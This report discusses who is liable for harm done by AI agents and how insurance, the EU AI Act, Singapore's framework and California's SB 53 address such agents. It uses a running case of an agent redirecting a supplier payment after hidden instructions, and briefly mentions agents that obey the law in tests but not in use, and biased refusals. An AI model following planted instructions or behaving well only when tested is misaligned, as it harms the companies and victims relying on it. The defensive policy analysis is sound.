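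The best-known lawsuit about an agent's actions does not settle who pays for mistakes. In March 2026 a US court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon. The case, described in JOLT Digest, is about unauthorised access to computers. An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, interprets the ruling as making users liable for what their agents do. That interpretation goes well beyond the ruling, which dealt with a temporary ban and, as Goryachev notes, is not a final decision.

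A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

### Is existing law enough?

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar who thinks tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) needs only targeted changes. For example, courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. They already handle similar disputes about what caused a harm in medical malpractice cases. The best reason not to rush new legislation is that courts can adapt general rules to cases no legislator foresaw, while a statute written for the agents of 2026 may soon be out of date.

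Christina Lee, in the same collection, sees a bigger gap in agency law. A developer can secretly set up a shopping agent to favour shops that pay the developer a share of their revenue. The developer then influences the agent much as a principal would, but agency law has no category for this role, so courts have no clear basis for imposing a principal's or an agent's duties on the developer.

Supporters of strict liability want developers or deployers to pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Suppose an agent saves a company €2,000 a month but causes outsiders €3,000 of harm a month, despite every reasonable precaution. The company pays nothing under negligence law, so it keeps using the agent. Strict liability would turn its saving into a loss of €1,000 a month, so it would switch the agent off or look for a safer one. Victims would also no longer have to prove fault, which is the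 hardest part of their case.

The main difficulty with strict liability is that companies can't respond sensibly to a risk they can't estimate. It might also drive careful companies away while small ones with few assets carry on, because a bankrupt company can't pay damages. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, proposed a narrower version. Developers of certain models would be strictly liable for some harm to third parties, but only if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a human done the same.

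### A duty on the agent to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves, and that agents in high-stakes settings be built to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. An agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The law already treats rights and duties as separable. A small child, for example, has rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a knife that could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. We blame the attacker for a stabbing, but if such a knife existed, it would be reasonable to require it to retract.

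Humans would remain responsible even if agents had this duty. Legislators could make it illegal to develop, possess, deploy or use an agent that does not follow the law, and could require a test before deployment. The case for the duty is strongest when governments use agents, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. An agent built only to obey would also lack the conscience and fear of prison that may lead a human official to refuse an illegal order.

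Getting agents to obey the law reliably is now a bigger obstacle than getting them to know it. GPT-4 already applied legal rules correctly in 82% of cases on one 2023 benchmark. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a legal precedent for law-following AI in Spain's entities without legal personality, but also examines the idea's technical limits. An agent might follow the law in tests but not in use, and testers cannot reliably rule this out.

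Perfect obedience to the law could cause problems too. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An agent that has learned men commit more violent crime might also refuse a man's request but accept the same one from a woman.

A law-following agent might not have prevented the invoice theft. Paying a supplier is legal, and the agent did not know that the new account belonged to a thief. A duty to follow the law helps most when the agent knows the facts and its user wants it to break the law. The duty also does not directly compensate the victim, because the agent has no money.

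### Should agents have legal status?

Some scholars have suggested making agents legal persons with their own assets to pay damages. The best argument for this concerns agents that nobody supervises. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them to run it. The paper points out that the agents are not legal persons and that it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what they do.

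Legal personhood for AI agents could make it easier for companies to avoid paying for harm. A company could give a risky agent €1,000 and leave it liable for a €100,000 loss. Legislators could require each agent to hold more capital or carry insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on the company without making the agent a person.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would keep every duty on an existing legal person. Under its proposed registry, an agent with no clear owner could not register, and one that had lost its owner would lose access once its credential expired. The registry does not exist yet, and it would work only where services check it. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an ownerless agent as a person.

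### Can insurers enforce good practice?

Most companies would pay damages through an insurer, which gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents. In theory, it inspects customers before selling them cover, charges careless ones more, makes certain precautions a condition of payment, and learns from claims which precautions work.

Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, compared this theory with the record of cyber insurance up to 2019. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and drew on several earlier studies. Insurers' forms collected only basic technical information about security, and 45% of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators did not include information security. Contracts rarely required customers to keep up basic precautions such as installing updates.

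Discounts were too small to change much. Suppose the invoice company pays €2,000 a year for insurance and would get 10% off for phoning suppliers to confirm changed bank details. With two ten-minute calls a day and staff time at €30 an hour, the company would spend about €2,500 a year to save €200, though it may have good reasons to make the calls anyway.

Woods and Moore blame competition between insurers. Brokers steered customers towards insurers that asked the fewest questions, and because brokers earned a percentage of the premium, they had little reason to negotiate lower prices in return for stricter duties. The payment card industry avoided this by agreeing on one security standard and threatening to cut off shops that ignored it, but insurers that did the same would probably break competition law. Insurers did succeed in helping customers after an incident. For the invoice company,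 an emergency line whose staff get the bank to freeze the money within an hour could help more than any questionnaire.

Cyber insurers' demands now influence which security controls companies buy, but it is less clear whether that has reduced losses. The 2026 workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues still describes cyber insurance as apparently ineffective at improving security practice.

### Early insurance for agents and the AIUC-1 standard

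Some insurers now sell AI-specific cover. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. Such a policy might not cover the invoice theft, because the agent may have been vulnerable to hidden instructions from its first day. Other insurers are limiting their cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for harm from generative AI to general liability policies.

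The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, links insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check a company's controls, and testers attack its agent at least every three months.

AIUC gains when more companies adopt its standard and buy cover, so it has a reason to make certification attractive and not too difficult. But an insurer that pays claims loses money if it certifies dangerous agents, so it has more reason to be strict than an auditor who only collects a fee. How much this helps depends on how much of the risk AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. The standard is evidence that combining audits, tests and insurance is feasible, but it is too new for anyone to have shown that certified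 agents cause fewer losses.

Insurers also have little data on which to base their prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* had to use loss figures from cyber insurance, and the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues leaves open whether insurers will gather enough data to design better incentives.

Shared models make insurance even harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing €1 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €100 million in a bad one. The average annual cost is the same, but the bad year would bankrupt a small insurer, and it could learn almost nothing about the risk from 20 years without a claim.

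### Safety and compensation are different goals

The claim that liability and insurance make agents safer is supported only by argument. Insurance has improved safety in at least one other field. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi concluded in 1989 that workers' compensation, for which US employers with more claims generally pay higher premiums, had substantially reduced deaths at work. But insurers can tell which employers are dangerous because workplace injuries are common, visible and easy to link to an employer. Losses caused by agents are not yet common, visible or easy to trace. Cyber insurance is the closer comparison, and its record is poor.

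Drivers in many countries must carry insurance so that the people they injure are compensated. This requirement would be worthwhile even if it prevented no accidents. A similar rule for agents that can move money or alter other people's records would need a minimum level of cover and a quick way to decide small claims, since a lawsuit over €4,800 could easily cost more than that. Insurers could pay the victim first and then argue among themselves over whether the developer, the deployer or the tool provider was at fault.

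## Do current laws and official guidance follow the evidence?

Laws and official guidance only partly follow the evidence. Limits on an agent's access have the strongest test results of any measure, but AI laws rarely mention them, and most official guidance recommending them is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed binding law, instead devotes an article to human oversight, although people often supervised agents poorly in tests. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and even then they will not cover the invoice agent.

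### Which agents does the EU's AI Act cover?

Whether the Act's strictest duties apply depends mainly on what a system is for. They cover "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products such as medical devices or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's examples of these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore normally high-risk, while one that pays a company's suppliers is not, even if both run on the same model.

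A company can bring an agent into the high-risk class by changing its use. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as set out with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its "provider". This is the Act's term for whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. An employer that uses an ordinary office assistant to rank job applications could then have all the same obligations as a maker of recruitment software.

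Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that files applications by date might qualify, but one that profiles applicants cannot. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, though it must document its reasoning and register the system.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.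 An exempt agent could therefore lose its exemption when it switches to a new model, if that counts as a significant change.

The articles that matter most for agents are these:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively and stop it |
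| 15 | Provider | The system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Authorities can obtain those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer suspends it if it presents a risk |
| 73 | Provider | The provider reports serious incidents |

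All of these are binding and written for AI in general. The 2026 amendments do mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that outside assessors use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. The code that mentions agents lists them among "other emerging AI technologies".

Some of the Act's other rules already apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems that deal directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule could cover the invoice agent if it writes to a supplier's staff, but it would not limit what the agent can do with the company's money.

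### Does the Act require agents to keep logs?

Companies that sell logging tools often present the Act as a reason to buy them. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, presents an unalterable record of every step a model takes as a way to comply with the article. Agent Liability EU, an unofficial website, tells deployers that their logs must be good enough to reconstruct what the system did at the time of an alleged failure. But Chu concluded in April 2026 that the Act does not require agents' actions to be logged.

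The text does not fully support either position. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. An agent that screens job applicants will need such logs from December 2027, or later if it was already on the market. The invoice agent will not need them under this Act.

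Annex III does not list agents as a category, and no article requires enough detail to reconstruct a long series of tool calls, as Chu notes. But an agent with a listed use is high-risk from the start unless an exemption applies, so the survey goes too far in suggesting that most agents escape the rules unless a national authority decides otherwise. The vendors describe good practice as if it were law, but Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or a record of every step.

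Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act does not explicitly require hiring systems to record who verified a result, so a recruitment agent's log might comply without showing whether a person had approved a rejection.

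*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues for a stricter reading, under which records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Its reason is that many serious failures come from confused delegation or poor oversight. This reading fits Article 12's purpose of making a system traceable, but it will bind companies only if a regulator or court adopts it.

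The six-month minimum is a clear improvement on current practice, since Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. It may still be too short for hiring, where bias can take longer to emerge. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so six months is not automatically enough.

Articles 21 and 26 also help investigators get records that elsewhere nobody can make companies hand over. For high-risk systems, authorities will be able to request the provider's logs, and the deployer will have to cooperate. Records held by a model developer or tool supplier are harder to reach. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, and that agreement could be written to cover those records.

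### Which incidents must companies report?

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This would probably include a recruitment agent illegally rejecting women. The definition excludes harmful actions that someone blocked in time, so the Act does not require reports of near misses.

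artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. A provider has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This rule suits AI agents well, because investigators can rerun a task only if the version that failed still exists.

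The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the article that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet. The Act also required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft on 26 September, in a consultation notice titled *AI Act* (2025).

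### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's framework follows the evidence more closely than the AI Act does. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it on 22 January and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The framework has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

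Rajah & Tann Asia's *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI* explains that the framework recommends least privilege and automatic monitoring. The framework also recommends that agents have their own identities and that people approve irreversible actions. Unlike many policies that rely on human approval, it recognises that the approvers can fail. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator lists automation bias among the risks. Organisations should therefore check whether their human oversight works.

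If the invoice company followed this advice, it would remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and have a person confirm each change. It could then plant a few false requests every month and count how many the approver caught. The first two steps draw on measures that have evidence from tests, and the third would produce new evidence, though Singapore's framework does not itself prove that these steps work.

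The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published voluntary joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026. The agencies treat agents mainly as a security problem to which established principles apply. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and require human approval for high-impact actions. This advice prioritises access limits, which have the strongest test evidence. However, the agencies' agreement is expert opinion, not a further test of those limits.

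### California, Washington and Beijing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It is binding, but it covers developers of the largest models, not companies that deploy agents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

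Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have met that test, even though other developers could learn from such events.

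An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stricter. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its outside safety checks, shutdown requirement and civil penalties. They are right about the first two. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. However, it does allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

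US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary measures, including the White House accord that commits six companies to hire auditors, the October practices for agent incidents, and NIST's identity tenets. The word "voluntary" can mislead, because the government also uses compulsory powers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. These powers affect which models companies can release, but not what permissions deployers give agents.

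China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement is too general to compare with the evidence on particular measures.

### How the requirements compare with the evidence

The grades below describe the evidence that each measure prevents harm from agents. When the best evidence comes from another field, the table lists that field.

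| Measure | Who asks for it | Binding? | Written for | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access separation | Singapore, Five Eyes, US agencies' October practices | Voluntary | Agents | Test evidence, strong |
| Audit logging | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses | AI in general | Feasibility evidence |
| General human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses | AI in general | Test evidence, mostly unfavourable where people approve every action |
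| Human approval of a few important actions | Singapore, Five Eyes | Voluntary | Agents | Argument, with indirect support |
| Stop control | AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses | AI in general | Feasibility evidence for a button, argument for a complete stop |
| Automatic monitoring | Singapore, US agencies' October practices | Voluntary | Agents | Test evidence, mainly for coding agents |
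| Verified identity | Singapore, NIST's tenets | Voluntary | Agents | Argument only |
| Outside audits | White House accord | Voluntary | Frontier AI companies | Argument for agents; outcome evidence from factories on auditors' independence |
| Incident reporting | AI Act, Article 73 | Binding, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 | AI in general | Argument for agents; outcome evidence from aviation on the number of reports |
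| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 | Binding | Frontier models | Same as above |
| Liability | EU product liability directive | Binding once in national law, due by 9 December 2026 | Products in general | Argument only |

A rule can be justified even when the evidence for it is weak. Liability compensates victims even if it does not prevent harm, and regulators need incident reports partly to collect the missing evidence. Mismatches between law and evidence are more serious when lawmakers treat a measure as protection without checking that it protects anyone, or leave out a measure that has done well in tests.

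### Relying on human oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

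An overseer could have all of these advantages and still approve almost everything. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, though trained overseers of high-risk systems might do better. The Act does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure how often they do.

Seth and Sankarapu also point out that the requirement to "correctly interpret" an output sets no threshold for accuracy and no method of checking. Chu notes that Article 14 does not specify which steps of an agent's 30-step plan a person should review, or whether irreversible steps need more attention. The 2026 amendments also weakened the general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

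The Act at least does not require approval of every action, the form of oversight that did worst in tests. It requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy, so a provider could concentrate it on a few irreversible steps. The article's most specific rule takes this approach by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

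Human oversight can also be valuable for reasons other than catching errors. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person to consider the case and explain the decision. That is a reason to provide human review on request, but it doesn't show that a recruiter who confirms 300 rejections a day will notice the unfair ones.

Regulators could reduce this mismatch without changing the Act. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and it could use them to interpret "effectively" as requiring providers and deployers to test whether human oversight works. For example, a deployer might plant 50 faulty recommendations a year among genuine ones. If its overseers caught only 10, it would have to reduce their workload, give them better information or take the decision away from the agent.

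### Access controls that few AI laws name

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording is broad enough to cover attacks that arrive through a tool's output, such as an instruction hidden in a job applicant's CV, but the Act does not name such attacks, and Chu objects that it does not address them. Article 15 also says that providers should, where appropriate, address attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err.

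Article 15 does not specify which defences to prefer. One provider could train its model to ignore hidden instructions, add a filter, and argue that the system is resilient. Another could stop any agent that reads strangers' text from also taking consequential actions. Tests support the second approach more strongly. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. This favours the second approach, although the article does not mention permissions.

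EU security laws are more specific. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers much of the software sold in the EU, requires protection against unauthorised access, for example through identity and access management. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, meeting that law's cybersecurity requirements can also count towards Article 15. But a ban on unauthorised access would not necessarily have prevented the invoice theft, because the company had authorised too much by letting the agent use both the database and the payment tool.

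EU rules for banks and other financial firms do address that fault. They require firms to apply least privilege when granting access and to separate duties, so that nobody has a combination of rights that would let them get around the controls. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents were common, but a bank that applied them to its agents would have to ask whether one credential should allow an agent both to change an account number and to send money to it. The invoice company is not a financial firm, so these rules don't apply to it.

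### Should laws state aims and leave the methods to standards?

Lawmakers can reply that laws should not prescribe access controls, because a statute takes years to change, while CaMeL and Progent both date from 2025 and may soon have better successors. The EU states an aim in law and lets technical standards describe ways to meet it. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but it can use another method if it can show that the method works.

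Some evidence supports the lawmakers' approach. Woods and Seymour's review of security controls found no support for laws that mandate specific ones. Tests of CaMeL also showed that strict separation can make an agent much less useful. A law that required such a design everywhere would reduce the usefulness even of agents that only summarise public documents.

This reply works only if standards arrive on time. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for Annex III uses by 16 months partly because the standards were late. Until they exist, a company has only general words such as "effectively" and "resilient" to follow, and vendors can supply their own interpretations, as they have with Article 12. Even when a standard does arrive, it may not follow the evidence.

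A rule can set a specific aim without prescribing a method. For agents that handle money, it could require that no text from an outsider can change where a payment goes unless someone has confirmed the change through a separate channel. The invoice company could comply by splitting permissions, by using a system such as CaMeL with suitable policies, or by having its payment software refuse any account that staff have not confirmed by phone. An auditor could test all three the same way, by sending the agent a few hundred invoices with hidden instructions and checking where the money went.
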